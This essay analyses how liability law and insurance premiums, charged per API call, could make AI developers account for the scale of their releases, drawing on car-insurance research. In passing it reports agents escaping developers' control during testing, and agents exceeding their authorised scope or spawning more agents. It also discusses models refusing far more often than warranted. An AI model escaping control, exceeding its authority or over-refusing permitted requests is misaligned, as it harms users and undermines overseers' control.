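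California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, which happened in July 2026 while the company was testing experimental models, before any release. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It specifically alleges missing safeguards and poor monitoring, which are again failures of care in the ordinary sense, and adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

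A group of advocacy organizations went much further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12, 2026, to halt further development, as reported in LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that no reliable method exists to control the companies' most advanced systems, which the groups consider a reason to stop. Weil thinks that when no such method exists, a developer escapes liability for negligence, because there is no precaution it failed to take.

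They support this with the companies' own warnings. Anthropic, for example, told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements could help a plaintiff relying on *Lance*, under which a drug maker's liability depends on what it knew or should have known. But the groups are suing under California's law on unfair business practices and want a court order rather than damages, so a court could decide the case without ruling on what negligence law requires.

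### One launch or 800 million users

Courts might accept that a launch can be careless, but they would probably find it harder to rule that 400 million users was reasonable and 800 million was not. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users by August 2025, more than 200 million above OpenAI's March estimate. The lawyers who asked for the California suits to be grouped cited this growth as evidence of how many people were at risk, but the faults they alleged were in ChatGPT's design, testing and warnings.

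A court that judges a launch as a whole compares its total benefits with its total harm. That comparison can show whether the model was worth releasing, but not how widely. The right scale depends on whether the last calls added were worth the harm they did. The table varies the residual harm in the worked example and holds everything else fixed, including the $1 million of care per billion calls. In the last two columns, the developer expects to be found negligent if its launch does more harm than good overall, so it shrinks the launch until it just passes that test.

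| Residual harm per billion calls | Best scale | Scale if courts examine only precautions | Welfare | Scale if courts also judge the launch as a whole | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | −10 | 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 10 | −70 | 0 | 0 |

Money is in millions of dollars and scale in billions of calls.

Judging whether the launch itself was careless helps a lot with the most dangerous model, which nobody should release. It makes no difference with the safest model, because 10 billion calls do more good than harm overall, even though the last 2 billion don't. For the model in the middle row, the developer cuts back to 8 billion, which is still twice the best number of calls.

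The factor of two comes from the shape of the benefits. If the residual harm is r, the net benefit of s billion calls is

(10 − r)s − s²/2

The net benefit is highest at s = 10 − r and falls to zero only at s = 2(10 − r). A court that asks only whether the whole launch was worthwhile would accept any release up to s = 2(10 − r). To find the best level, it would have to know how much customers valued the last few calls. Under strict liability the court needs to know only the harm, because the developer can see what its customers will pay and work out the best level itself.

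Causation is another obstacle. Suppose a court did decide that 8 billion calls were reasonable and 10 billion were too many. If every call is equally risky, only a fifth of the victims were hurt by the excess, and nobody can tell which ones. Civil plaintiffs normally have to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused their injury, and each victim here could show only a 20 percent probability. If 400 million users were reasonable and the developer had 800 million, the probability would be exactly half, still not enough. If the whole launch was careless, though, every victim can say that the harm wouldn't have happened without it.

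Courts could still limit scale through broad rules. They could find it careless to offer a model to children, or to open it to the public before a small group had tried it. According to Dari Mattiacci, Gilles expected courts to use general rules like these when the facts of each case were too expensive to investigate. Courts could also consider how a developer releases a model. With open weights, anyone can download the model and run it where the developer can't see. Ramakrishnan notes that victims of a cyberattack may then struggle to prove which model the attacker used, but that courts are more likely to find a developer negligent if it chose this riskier kind of release without a good reason. None of these rules would prevent a developer with 400 million adult users from adding more.

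Resolving the disagreement between Weil and Ramakrishnan would take a clearer case than GPT-4o. The developer would have to run every known test, find that a serious risk remained and release the model anyway, and that risk would have to cause the harm. Weil's prediction would be wrong if an appeals court upheld a finding of negligence, and right if judges dismissed the case because a developer has no duty to hold back a well-tested model. A settlement wouldn't answer the question, and a jury verdict might not either, since juries usually don't give reasons.

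To rule that the scale of a release was itself careless, a court would have to find that releasing a model to 20 partners was reasonable but that releasing the same model to everyone, on the same day and with the same safeguards, was not. Negligence law would then cover the decision to release widely, but it probably still would not cover the choice between 400 million and 800 million users.

### What an insurer would ask about a launch

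If Ramakrishnan is right, an insurer covering an AI developer has to consider how the company decides to launch. The insurer would want to know how much testing the company planned and how much it did, who could postpone a release, whether anyone on the safety team objected, and whether a smaller group used the model first. A developer with good answers would be less likely to lose a lawsuit and could pay a lower rate.

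This would charge for scale indirectly, even if no court ever ruled on the right number of users. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a court will find a launch careless and make the developer pay for all the residual harm. The fair premium is then $0.2 million per billion calls, the same as for a developer that always owed a tenth of the harm. If the developer improves its launch process and cuts that chance to one in a hundred, the premium falls to $0.02 million per billion calls, even though each call may do as much harm to strangers as before.

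Asking these questions could also create evidence against the developer. Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks, because the resulting records help plaintiffs show that the company knew about the danger and can expose it to punitive damages. A developer that tells its insurer that its safety team asked for another month creates another written record of the request. If it leaves the request out and the insurer finds out, the insurer may refuse to pay.

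## The view that insurers charge for activity as a matter of course

An insurer can ask for a usage figure to learn how much customers use a model, but it has to question staff and read internal records to learn whether the developer launches its models carefully. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout relies on this difference and concentrates on care, because insurers often find it harder to assess and therefore harder to encourage. If insurers can correct care levels, he writes, it "often more or less follows" that they correct activity levels too.

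Trout's claim that insurers routinely charge for activity appears in a footnote, where he also says that he mostly glosses over the difference between care and activity, so the claim is more of a working assumption than a result. He works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that would gain if governments relied on insurers to make AI safer, though he says the company did not fund the research.

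The economist William Vickrey, in *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance* (1968), had given a fuller version of the reasoning. Anyone can see whether a person takes the bus or the car, so an insurer can charge for that choice in advance. It's much harder to see whether a driver is paying attention, and Vickrey thought only a charge after an accident could give drivers the right reason to be careful. But he also complained that car insurers mostly didn't charge for activity, though they could have.

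### Estimates and audits

Business insurers usually charge for activity. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook on insurance pricing for actuaries, treats exposure as the basic unit for calculating a premium. The insurer divides the number of past claims by past exposure to get claims per unit, multiplies that by the average size of a claim, and adds its expenses, a margin for risk and a profit.

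Suppose a group of shops with total sales of $500 million had 50 claims averaging $20,000. The claims come to $1 million, or $2 for every $1,000 of sales. Before the insurer's additions, a shop with sales of $2 million should pay $4,000.

A shop can't know its sales for the year in advance, so insurers ask a business for last year's revenue and its projection for the coming year, according to a commentary published by IRMI, an American insurance reference publisher. Insurers base the first bill on the projection. After the year ends, they check the accounts in a premium audit. If the shop sold $3 million, it owes another $2,000, and if it sold less than it projected, it gets money back. These adjustments are routine enough that Werner and Modlin teach actuaries to allow for them when estimating how much premium a year's policies will bring in.

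The same procedure would work for the strictly liable developer in the worked example. If it expects 5 billion calls, it pays $10 million at the start of the year. If it reaches 8 billion, the audit adds $6 million. Because the developer knows the rate from the start, it knows in July that another billion calls will add $2 million to its premium, even if the bill comes the following January.

Without the audit, the insurer would charge nothing for growth in use during the year and would account for it only in the next year's projection. The audit corrects the quantity but not the rate, so if the model turns out to be more dangerous than the insurer assumed, the insurer normally has to wait for the next policy to charge more per call.

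### The charge for the next billion calls

A flat premium lets the strictly liable developer expand to 10 billion calls, as in the earlier example. Suppose the law requires the developer to insure itself fully, and the insurer can check that the developer takes care. If the insurer expects the expansion, it charges a flat $20 million. This covers the expected claims, so the insurer has no reason to object.

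The table compares this with two other premiums that also cover the expected claims exactly.

| Premium | Charge for the next billion calls | Calls (billions) | Total premium | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $20 million | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| $9 million plus $1 million per billion calls | 1 | 9 | 18 | 31.5 |
| $2 million per billion calls | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

All money figures without a dollar sign are in millions of dollars.

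The developer pays the largest total premium in the row where it has the least reason to hold back. A flat premium can stop a launch but not reduce its size. Doubling the premium to $40 million would leave the developer and its customers with less money, but the developer would still handle 10 billion calls. Above $50 million, the premium would exceed everything the developer and its customers gain from the model after paying for care, so the developer wouldn't launch.

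Competition should push insurers toward charging by the call. The developer and its customers are $2 million better off with the last premium in the table than with the first, so a rival insurer could win the business by offering the last one, as long as counting the calls costs less than $2 million. But competition doesn't always have this effect, since car insurers were slow to start charging by the mile.

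### Car insurance by the mile

Premiums for some vehicles depend on how much they are used. Edlin (2002), in *Per-Mile Premiums for Auto Insurance*, notes that American insurers rate taxis and buses by mileage or gross receipts, because the rates are high and a parked vehicle poses no risk. Ordinary drivers mostly pay by the year. State Farm, for example, typically gave a 15 percent discount to drivers who estimated they would drive under 7,500 miles a year. Nationally, drivers below that threshold averaged 3,600 miles a year and those above it averaged 13,000.

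Vickrey explained in 1968 why discounts like this stay small. Insurers relied on what customers told them about their driving and checked little of it. A company that offered a large discount for low mileage would attract people willing to lie about it, who might also be worse risks. Because the discounts were small, drivers saw the premium as part of the cost of owning a car and ignored it when deciding whether to make another trip. But the premium did discourage people from keeping a second car they would rarely have used. A flat premium for AI developers would have a similar fault, because it would burden small releases most.

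He proposed several ways to charge for miles. An insurer could read the odometer at the end of the year and give a rebate, if manufacturers made odometers harder to turn back. It could sell insurance with tires, which wear out as people drive, though someone might buy tires at a cheap rural rate and use them in a city. Or it could sell insurance with gasoline, at rates that varied by location.

Edlin, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, turned Vickrey's argument into a model. Let M be the total miles that everyone drives, l the length of road lanes, and A the total cost of accidents:

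A = c₁M + c₂M²/l

The first term covers accidents involving one car, such as driving into a tree. The second covers collisions between cars, which become more likely as traffic gets denser. Dividing by M gives the average cost per mile, c₁ + c₂M/l. But one more mile adds c₁ + 2c₂M/l, because the extra driving also raises the risk for everyone else on the road. Edlin put the average insured cost in the United States at about 4 cents a mile and the cost of an extra mile at about 7.5 cents.

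He then estimated what would happen if insurers charged the average cost by the mile instead of by the year. This would raise the price of driving each mile about as much as a 70 percent rise in gasoline prices. From studies of how drivers respond to gasoline prices, he calculated that Americans would drive a little over 9 percent less. The country would save $9.8 billion to $12.7 billion a year in insured accident costs, or $58 to $75 per insured vehicle, after subtracting the value of the trips drivers gave up.

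Bordoff and Noel (2008), in *Pay-As-You-Drive Auto Insurance*, predicted that driving would fall by 8 percent. But they estimated a much larger benefit, $50 billion to $60 billion a year, after counting other harms such as pollution and dependence on oil. They also expected almost two-thirds of households to pay less, because under annual premiums people who drive little subsidize people who drive a lot.

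Most insurers still hadn't switched to mileage-based policies, and Edlin's explanation for this weakens Trout's claim. An insurer that switched alone and its customers would together gain only about $31 per vehicle a year. Much of the rest of the benefit would go to other companies and their customers, who would have fewer collisions with its drivers. Once rivals copied the policy, competition would force insurers to pass even the $31 on to customers. If checking a car's mileage cost $40 a year, no single insurer would want to do it, even though society would gain at least $58. Bordoff and Noel proposed a $100 federal tax credit for each new mileage-based policy to close this gap.

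Counting activity is therefore easier than judging care, but insurers will count it only if doing so costs less than they expect to gain from it.

### What an extra mile costs

A driver with a pure per-mile premium pays twice as much for driving twice as far, but claims rise more slowly than distance. Ferreira and Minikel (2012) matched insurance claims to odometer readings for private cars in Massachusetts, covering about 2.9 million car-years and 34 billion miles. Claims cost rose in proportion to annual mileage raised to the power of 0.36, so a car driven twice as far cost its insurer only about 28 percent more. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023), a study of driving data recorded in vehicles, also found that claims increase less than proportionally with distance.

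Part of the curve comes from how Ferreira and Minikel had to measure mileage. The odometer readings didn't line up exactly with the policy year, which blurred the difference between high and low mileage. Grouping different kinds of drivers together also flattened the relationship. For adult drivers in one group of towns, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.54 when the researchers used only cars whose readings closely matched the policy year. Even then, doubling the mileage raised the claims cost by only about 45 percent.

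If the expected claims cost is k·mᵇ for m miles, the next mile costs b times as much as the average mile. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year and costs the insurer $600 in claims costs 5 cents a mile on average. If b is 0.4, the next mile costs 2 cents. A premium of 5 cents a mile would cover the claims but overcharge for extra trips. The insurer could instead charge 2 cents a mile and an annual fee of $360. Ferreira and Minikel suggest this kind of premium, partly because the fee would also help pay for the paperwork and the mileage checks.

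These figures compare different drivers, so they may understate how much an extra mile adds to any one driver's risk. Vickrey suspected that people who drive a lot become better at it. The insurer's claims also leave out some of the danger to everyone else. Edlin calculated that if a typical driver's accidents rose only half as fast as their miles, total accidents could still rise roughly in proportion to everyone's miles, because more traffic makes the roads more dangerous. A charge of 2 cents would then be too low from society's point of view.

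### How much drivers cut back

Predictions that people will drive 8 or 9 percent less are based on how drivers respond to gasoline prices, and direct tests have found smaller effects. The most careful test took place around Minneapolis and St. Paul in 2004 and 2005. *Mileage-Based User Fee Demonstration Project* (Buxbaum, 2006) reports that researchers recruited 130 households and put recording devices in their cars. They randomly assigned prices of 5 to 25 cents a mile, and a control group paid nothing. Each household that was charged received a budget large enough to cover its usual driving and kept whatever it didn't spend.

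Priced vehicles averaged 45.4 miles a day and unpriced ones 47.5, a difference of 4.4 percent. Most of the effect came in the first summer, when priced vehicles averaged 46.4 miles and unpriced ones 49.8, and there was almost no difference the following winter. Higher prices didn't reliably lead to less driving. Vehicles charged a flat 20 cents a mile went 23 percent farther than unpriced ones, which Buxbaum attributes to the small number of vehicles at each price. The team also lost several months of data after failing to mail out replacement devices. Some households could move trips to another car that had no price on it, so total driving may have fallen by less than 4.4 percent.

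In Texas, the insurer Progressive tested mileage-based insurance with more than 1,200 drivers from 1998 to 2001, according to the Federal Highway Administration. A later project with a regional planning body, described in *North Central Texas Pay-As-You-Drive Insurance Pilot Program* (2009), paid volunteers to drive less, and they cut their mileage by 5 percent on average. Ordinary policyholders might respond less, because volunteers probably find it easier than most people to reduce their driving.

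*Selection and Unraveling in Automobile Insurance* (Berry, Gillingham and Levinsohn, 2019), a preliminary draft, examines how people drove under a real insurance bill, which neither the Minnesota experiment nor the payments to Texas volunteers involved. The bill came from MetroMile, which typically charged $29 a month plus 6 cents a mile. Some customers had carried its tracking device for months before they bought a policy, so the economists could compare their driving before and after. With the policy, these customers made slightly shorter trips but more of them, and their total mileage rose about 7 percent. The draft offers several explanations. Some people may have switched because they saved money, and spent part of it on driving. Others may already have cut back when they first got the device, or bought a policy just as they expected to make more trips.

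Charging by the mile may change the insurance market even if nobody drives less. MetroMile's average customer was at the 27th percentile of all drivers for distance. If drivers like these leave insurers that charge flat premiums, those insurers keep the people who drive most and have to raise their prices, which pushes more people to switch. In a simulation by Berry and colleagues, almost 80 percent of the market switched to per-mile policies within ten years, provided customers came to see them as being as good as the old ones. That would make premiums fairer to people who drive little, but it would reduce accidents only if people drove less.

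### From miles to model calls

For the same approach to work with AI, insurers would need a unit that tracks harm, which could be revenue, users or API calls. API calls should be easier to count than miles were, because a developer that sells its model by the call already counts them to bill its customers. This strengthens Trout's claim for AI, since the cost of checking mileage was the main obstacle to per-mile car insurance.

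The policyholder also has to control the quantity. A driver can skip a trip, but the number of calls to an AI model depends on the developer's customers. A premium of $2 million per billion calls comes to 0.2 cents a call. If the developer charges by the call, it can add this to its price, and customers will drop the calls that are worth less to them than the new price. If it sells unlimited use for a monthly fee, it has to pay the premium itself or limit heavy users. Once it releases a model's weights openly, it can't count or limit the calls.

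Finally, the law has to make the policyholder pay for the harm. Car insurance premiums reflect mileage even where drivers are liable only for negligence, because ordinary drivers make mistakes and every mile is another chance to make one. But a developer's tests and safeguards cover billions of calls at once, so if a court decides they were good enough, the developer may owe nothing for harm from any of those calls. The per-call premiums in the table therefore depend on strict liability.

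Even drivers' liability covers only part of the harm they do. Vickrey cites a study that put total losses from injury accidents in Michigan in 1958 at $178.2 million. Within about three years, the victims had received $46.7 million in legal settlements, about a quarter of their losses. Other losses never become claims. When a car breaks down on a narrow road in heavy traffic, Vickrey notes, the delay can cost other motorists hundreds of dollars in total, but nobody sues over a loss of a dollar or so. If a widely used AI model cost a million strangers a few dollars each, few of them would sue individually, and an insurer would have few claims from which to set a rate.

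## The view that wide and fast use should not be charged for

A widely used AI model can also benefit a million strangers by a few dollars each. If a programmer uses one to fix a flaw in free software, everyone who runs the software is safer, but they don't pay the programmer or the AI developer. *Negative liability* (2009) treats harms and benefits to outsiders as symmetrical. The law generally makes people pay for harming others, but it has no general rule that makes them pay for benefits they receive from others.

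Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability for AI. A developer that pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit will release too little. He argues that the problem is worse for today's leading models because they are as general-purpose as computers or the internet, and such technologies are especially likely to benefit people who never pay for them. A charge that slows a release would also delay those benefits.

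Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argued in 2024 that specific applications should give rise to liability but the underlying models should not. Ramakrishnan rejects the idea that developers should never be liable for misuse. He wants both negligence law and regulation, but he objects to making developers pay when releasing the model was justified.

### The example with an outside benefit

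In the worked example, the model's use harmed strangers and brought them no benefit. Suppose every billion calls now also brings strangers $2 million in benefits, which offsets the $2 million of harm. The developer should then expand until the next call is worth only its cost of care, which happens at 10 billion calls and gives welfare of $50 million. Under strict liability, or a premium of $2 million per billion calls, the developer stops at 8 billion calls and welfare is $48 million. The charge therefore reduces welfare by $2 million, whereas it raised welfare by the same amount in the original example.

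More generally, if the residual harm is r and the outside benefit is b, the best scale is 10 − r + b. The loss, meaning the amount by which welfare falls short of the best possible, is

(r − b)²/2 under negligence, and b²/2 under strict liability

With a residual harm of 2, the losses are:

| Outside benefit per billion calls | Best scale | Loss under negligence | Loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
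| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Money is in millions of dollars and scale in billions of calls.

In this example, no charge and a full charge do equally well when the outside benefit is half the residual harm. To show that no charge is better, opponents of a charge therefore need only show that AI does strangers more than half as much good as harm. When the outside benefit is 3, even a developer that pays nothing for residual harm releases too little.

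Kim (2006) reached a similar general result in *Strict liability versus negligence when the injurer's activity involves positive externalities*. Negligence can do better than strict liability if an activity has outside benefits unrelated to its accidents and courts set the right standard of care, but not if the other outside effects are harmful. For example, if the model's electricity use also did $1 million of environmental damage per billion calls and there were no outside benefit, the best scale would be 7 billion calls. Strict liability for accidents would still lead to 8 billion, but negligence would lead to 10 billion.

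Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, also considers whether people expose each other to similar risks. Drivers do, but the victim of an AI-assisted scam poses no comparable risk to the developer. This imbalance favors strict liability for AI, even if large benefits to others count against it.

### What the model would refuse to do

A developer also decides which questions its model will answer. Ramakrishnan's example is a question about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to harm themselves, it might make the model refuse far more often than it should. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if answering was unjustified.

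Strict liability could also affect which customers a developer serves. Ramakrishnan notes that some people who use consumer chatbots have mental health problems, so selling to the public probably carries more liability than selling equally profitable services to businesses. A strictly liable developer might therefore choose to serve businesses instead. A negligence rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since even careful developers face lawsuits. Judges can reduce it further with no-duty rulings, such as the ruling that car dealers needn't check whether their customers have valid licenses.

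A premium based only on the number of calls wouldn't directly encourage refusals, since the developer would pay the same whether the model answered or not. But an insurer that kept paying claims over medicine doses would probably raise the rate or ask the developer to block questions about them.

Ramakrishnan points to vaccines as evidence that liability can drive useful products off the market. He cites research which found that vaccine research flourished and several new vaccines won approval after legislators shielded manufacturers from liability. Vaccines are a favorable case for his argument because they also protect people who don't take them, by slowing the spread of disease. It's less clear how much many uses of AI benefit people who don't use it.

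### Paying for the benefits separately

Shavell rejects the claim that strict liability undesirably discourages useful activities. He argues that if a firm does less once it has to pay for its harm, the activity it gave up was doing more harm than good. He assumes here that nobody else benefits from the activity, so he deals with outside benefits separately.

Shavell imagines a blasting firm that does $5,000 of harm on each job but also brings the community $1,000 of benefits, perhaps by hiring more people. The firm should pay the difference, $4,000. Strict liability charges it $5,000 and negligence charges it nothing, so neither is right, and Shavell concedes that the better rule depends on the size of the harm and the benefit. But strict liability combined with a $1,000 subsidy would make the firm pay the right amount. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*,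 also recommends subsidies, such as grants, tax credits and prizes, for AI development that benefits outsiders.

When the subsidy equals the harm, as in the worked example, the developer handles 10 billion calls, the same number as under negligence. But the two systems can lead to different amounts of safety work. Suppose the developer could spend another $0.5 million per billion calls on research that would halve the residual harm to $1 million, and courts wouldn't notice if it didn't. Under negligence, it has no reason to spend the money. Under strict liability with the subsidy, it saves $1 million for every $0.5 million it spends, so it does the research. It then expands to 10.5 billion calls, and welfare rises from $50 million to about $55 million.

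The two systems also differ in who pays. Under negligence, the victims bear $20 million of harm so that everyone else can have cheaper AI. *Just Strict Liability* similarly criticizes lenient negligence rules because they can act as a subsidy for activities that courts or legislators favor.

Ramakrishnan doubts that governments could calculate the right subsidy even for cars, let alone for AI, which has so many unpredictable uses. He also thinks a legislature is unlikely to create a subsidy scheme soon, and until one does, courts still have to choose a liability rule. Even with a general subsidy, he argues, models would still refuse some useful requests. If a request for computer code might come from a hacker, a strictly liable developer has a reason to block it, however much public money the developer receives. Only a subsidy specifically for providing that ability would remove this reason.

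His first answer is also a problem for his own position, because if outside benefits are too hard to estimate for a subsidy, it's also hard to know whether they are large enough to justify charging nothing for the residual harm. Ramakrishnan would let courts weigh benefits case by case, but the courts would still need evidence of how large the benefits were.

### Customers who already bear the risk

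Some of the harm from AI falls on its own customers. In the earlier example, customers who understood the risk bought 8 billion calls even under a negligence rule. Strict liability wouldn't change that number, because customers would pay $2 million more per billion calls and receive $2 million in expected compensation. But if the government collected the $2 million as a tax and didn't compensate the customers, they would bear both the tax and the harm. They would then buy only 6 billion calls, and welfare would fall from $32 million to $30 million.

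Even when the money goes to injured customers, many of them already have insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would make these customers pay twice for the same cover. Suppose a customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI-related injury with a $10,000 medical bill. The customer's health insurer charges $10 for that risk. If the developer is strictly liable, its insurer charges another $10, which the developer adds to the product's price. The customer then pays $20, plus both insurers' expenses, to cover one injury.

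Strict liability may also make the product safer, but Geistfeld argues that customers still lose if the extra safety is worth less to them than the extra cost of insurance. The second $10 need not be entirely wasted. If the health insurer could recover its payment from the developer's insurer, it could charge lower premiums, and the remaining cost would be the expense of transferring the money.

Logue considers the same health insurance and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that because its price doesn't depend on AI use, customers have no financial reason to avoid risky products or demand safer ones. He also thinks people misjudge the risks. Geistfeld is mainly concerned with the cost of compensating people, while Logue is mainly concerned with who has a reason to prevent the injury. Even when an injury is fully insured, it may be one the developer should have had a reason to prevent.

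Geistfeld's argument is weaker for harm to third parties. A fraud victim may have no insurance that covers the stolen savings, and someone who never buys the product doesn't pay its higher price. But if nearly everyone becomes a customer, the same people will pay the higher prices and receive the compensation.

Ramakrishnan raises a different insurance problem. He thinks the risk is hard to insure because a developer can't foresee all the ways people might misuse such a versatile model. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They compare it to cyber insurance, which started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. If they are right, developers will be able to buy cover, but the customers Geistfeld describes may still pay twice for it.

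### Staying small to avoid safeguards

Gilo and Guttel (2009), in *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, argue that negligence liability can lead to too little activity as well as too much. Under Learned Hand's formula, a small firm may do too little harm to justify an expensive precaution, so it may decide not to grow in order to avoid having to take that precaution.

In Gilo and Guttel's example, a factory can prevent all its pollution by building a taller smokestack for $120. At low output it earns $1,000 and causes $110 of harm, so the court doesn't require the smokestack. At high output it earns $1,100 and causes $130 of harm, so the court requires it.

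| Factory's choice | What it keeps under negligence | What it keeps if it pays for all harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low output, existing smokestack | $1,000 | $890 |
| High output, existing smokestack | $970 | $970 |
| High output, taller smokestack | $980 | $980 |

The last column is also the net benefit to society. Under negligence the factory stays small, and society gets $890 instead of $980.

*Insufficient Analysis of Insufficient Activity*, a published response, describes Gilo and Guttel's remedy as liability for skipping a precaution, even one that isn't worth its cost, when the threat of liability would remove the incentive to keep activity low. Strict liability seems a simpler solution, because in the table a factory that pays for all its harm chooses high output and builds the smokestack. Epstein (2009) makes this point in *Activity Levels Under the Hand Formula*, a comment on Gilo and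 Guttel's article, arguing that strict liability corrects both care and activity without requiring courts to assess either.

Even an imperfect premium would encourage the factory to produce more. Suppose an insurer couldn't see the smokestack and charged $110 for low output and $130 for high output. The factory would choose high output without the taller smokestack, and society would get $970. By contrast, a tax on output added to the negligence rule would give the factory another reason to keep output low.

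An AI developer might similarly keep a model in a small preview to avoid building an expensive system for detecting dangerous requests. This makes sense only if the system would cost more than the developer would earn by growing. A company that could go from a few thousand users to hundreds of millions would usually earn far more than the system costs, so the problem seems more likely with small developers or minor features.

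### Helpful and harmful uses

The case for charging nothing is weaker if the benefits and the harms come from different uses. Suppose half the demand in the worked example is for ordinary calls, such as tutoring, that benefit strangers by $4 million per billion calls and do no harm. The other half is for risky calls that do $4 million of harm per billion and don't benefit strangers. If the developer handles equal numbers of each, the averages are still $2 million of benefit and $2 million of harm per billion calls.

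| Charge | Ordinary calls | Risky calls | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| $2 million per billion on all calls | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| $4 million per billion on risky calls only | 5 | 3 | 54 |

Calls are in billions and welfare is in millions of dollars.

Charging for every call is worse than charging for none, but charging only for risky calls is better than either, even without a subsidy. The last two rows have the same total number of calls, so an insurer would need to know what people used the model for as well as how much they used it.

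The uses may be difficult to separate because the same code can help one person break into a network and another protect it. Ramakrishnan also doubts that courts could draw a clear line between a dangerous ability, such as attacking critical infrastructure without human help, and the lesser ability to find flaws in code. An insurer wouldn't need a single line because it could charge several rates, but it would still need to estimate the risk of each kind of use.

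To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to estimate both the outside benefit and the harm of the same use. For finding software flaws, they would compare what the repairs are worth to people who didn't pay for them with the losses from attacks that wouldn't have happened without the model. Ramakrishnan argues from examples and gives no such figures, and the numbers in Shavell's blasting example are hypothetical. Ramakrishnan calls it an open empirical question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

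The estimates would also have to show how benefits and harms change as more people use the model. For instance, Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview may have been able to fix software that millions of other people rely on. If the first few users provide most of the benefit to others and later users do most of the harm, there would be a case for charging for wider release even if the model did a great deal of good overall.

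## Whether revenue, users or API calls measure the risk

To charge for a wider release, an insurer has to choose something to count. A shop's insurer often counts sales, because a busier shop has more customers who might slip on the floor. An AI developer's sales are just as easy to look up, but they can miss growth in use. Many people use AI models for free, and if the price of a call falls by half while the number of calls doubles, revenue from calls stays the same.

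### What makes a good exposure base

In 1929 the actuary Paul Dorweiler wrote that an exposure base should vary with the hazard and should be practical, preferably something already in use. Biondi and Thompson, in *Inflation Sensitive Exposure Bases for General Liability Insurance*, added that customers shouldn't be able to manipulate it easily. In the actuarial textbook chapter *Ratemaking*, McClenahan explains that past practice matters too, because an insurer that changes the base may no longer be able to use its old claims records.

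An exposure base measures risk only roughly. Bouska (1989), in *Exposure Bases Revisited*, compares a car in a locked garage with the same car on a crowded street with a drunk driver. Car insurers count a month of either as one car-month. Bouska advises choosing the factor with the most uniform relationship to losses, so that fifty units cost fifty times as much to insure as one, and using the other factors to adjust the rate. An insurer of AI could therefore count API calls and charge more per call for a model that can make payments.

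Bouska describes several ways a base can fail, including temporal mismatch, when the units and the claims fall in different years. A manufacturer that has closed has no sales, but its old machines can still injure people. Similarly, an AI agent might write an accounting program this year that goes wrong in 2029, long after the developer has paid its premium for the calls that produced the software.

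Interpretive mismatch happens when a policy turns out to cover more than the insurer expected when it chose the base. Suppose an insurer charges for each ton of waste a factory produces this year, and a court then makes the insurer pay for pollution from earlier waste, for which it collected no premium. An insurer that counted calls to a developer's own servers would face the same problem if a court decided that the policy also covered copies of the model on other people's computers.

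Bouska's third problem, complexity of hazard, arises when so many things affect losses that none of them works well as a base. Bouska's example is liability insurance for company directors, where the risk depends on the share price, takeover offers, firing policies and much else. A company with twice as many directors probably doesn't have twice the risk. The risk from AI agents may be just as hard to measure. Zhu notes in *Insurance of Agentic AI* (2026) that besides producing information, agents make plans, operate other software, carry out decisions and make lasting changes to digital and physical systems.

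For very large customers, the standard base matters less. An insurer may work out a trucking company's premium in the usual way, divide it by the miles the company expects to drive, and charge the resulting rate for each mile it actually drives. The same method would suit a big AI developer, with API calls in place of miles.

Insurers sometimes set a large customer's premium from its own past losses instead of using their standard rates. This makes sense for a trucking company with hundreds of crashes on record, but less so for an AI developer, because its past claims are a poor guide to the worst harm its next model might cause.

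### What AI companies pay for now

Most insurers that cover AI companies treat them like any other technology company. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox base the premium for their standard policies on revenue, headcount, sector and past claims. They don't assess how the AI model behaves.

Vouch's *How Much Does Business Insurance Cost for AI Companies?* adds the amount of capital a company has raised. Vouch explains that higher revenue suggests bigger contracts, and that insurers take a $50 million funding round as a sign that a lawsuit could be expensive. These figures measure how much the company has at stake, which is only loosely related to how much people use its model. A start-up could face a higher premium after a funding round without gaining any users.

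Specialist insurers examine the AI itself more closely, but they mainly assess how safe it is. Klaimee, a start-up that insures AI agents, scans public data about an agent, asks 30 questions about how the company governs it, and runs more than 100 tests of how it fails. The results determine a risk score and the price.

Cowbell, an American insurer, launched a policy in November 2026 for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that Cowbell considers how a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls govern them. The policy covers an "AI Incident", which includes cases where an AI tool "exceeds its authorised scope" or "acts without required approval".

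Neither Klaimee's description nor Bacudo's mentions a price per agent, conversation or call. Cowbell's policy, however, may cover the charges an agent runs up when it gets stuck in a loop. In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent that prepares price quotes keeps launching more agents. An insurer that charged per agent would have to decide whether to count them all.

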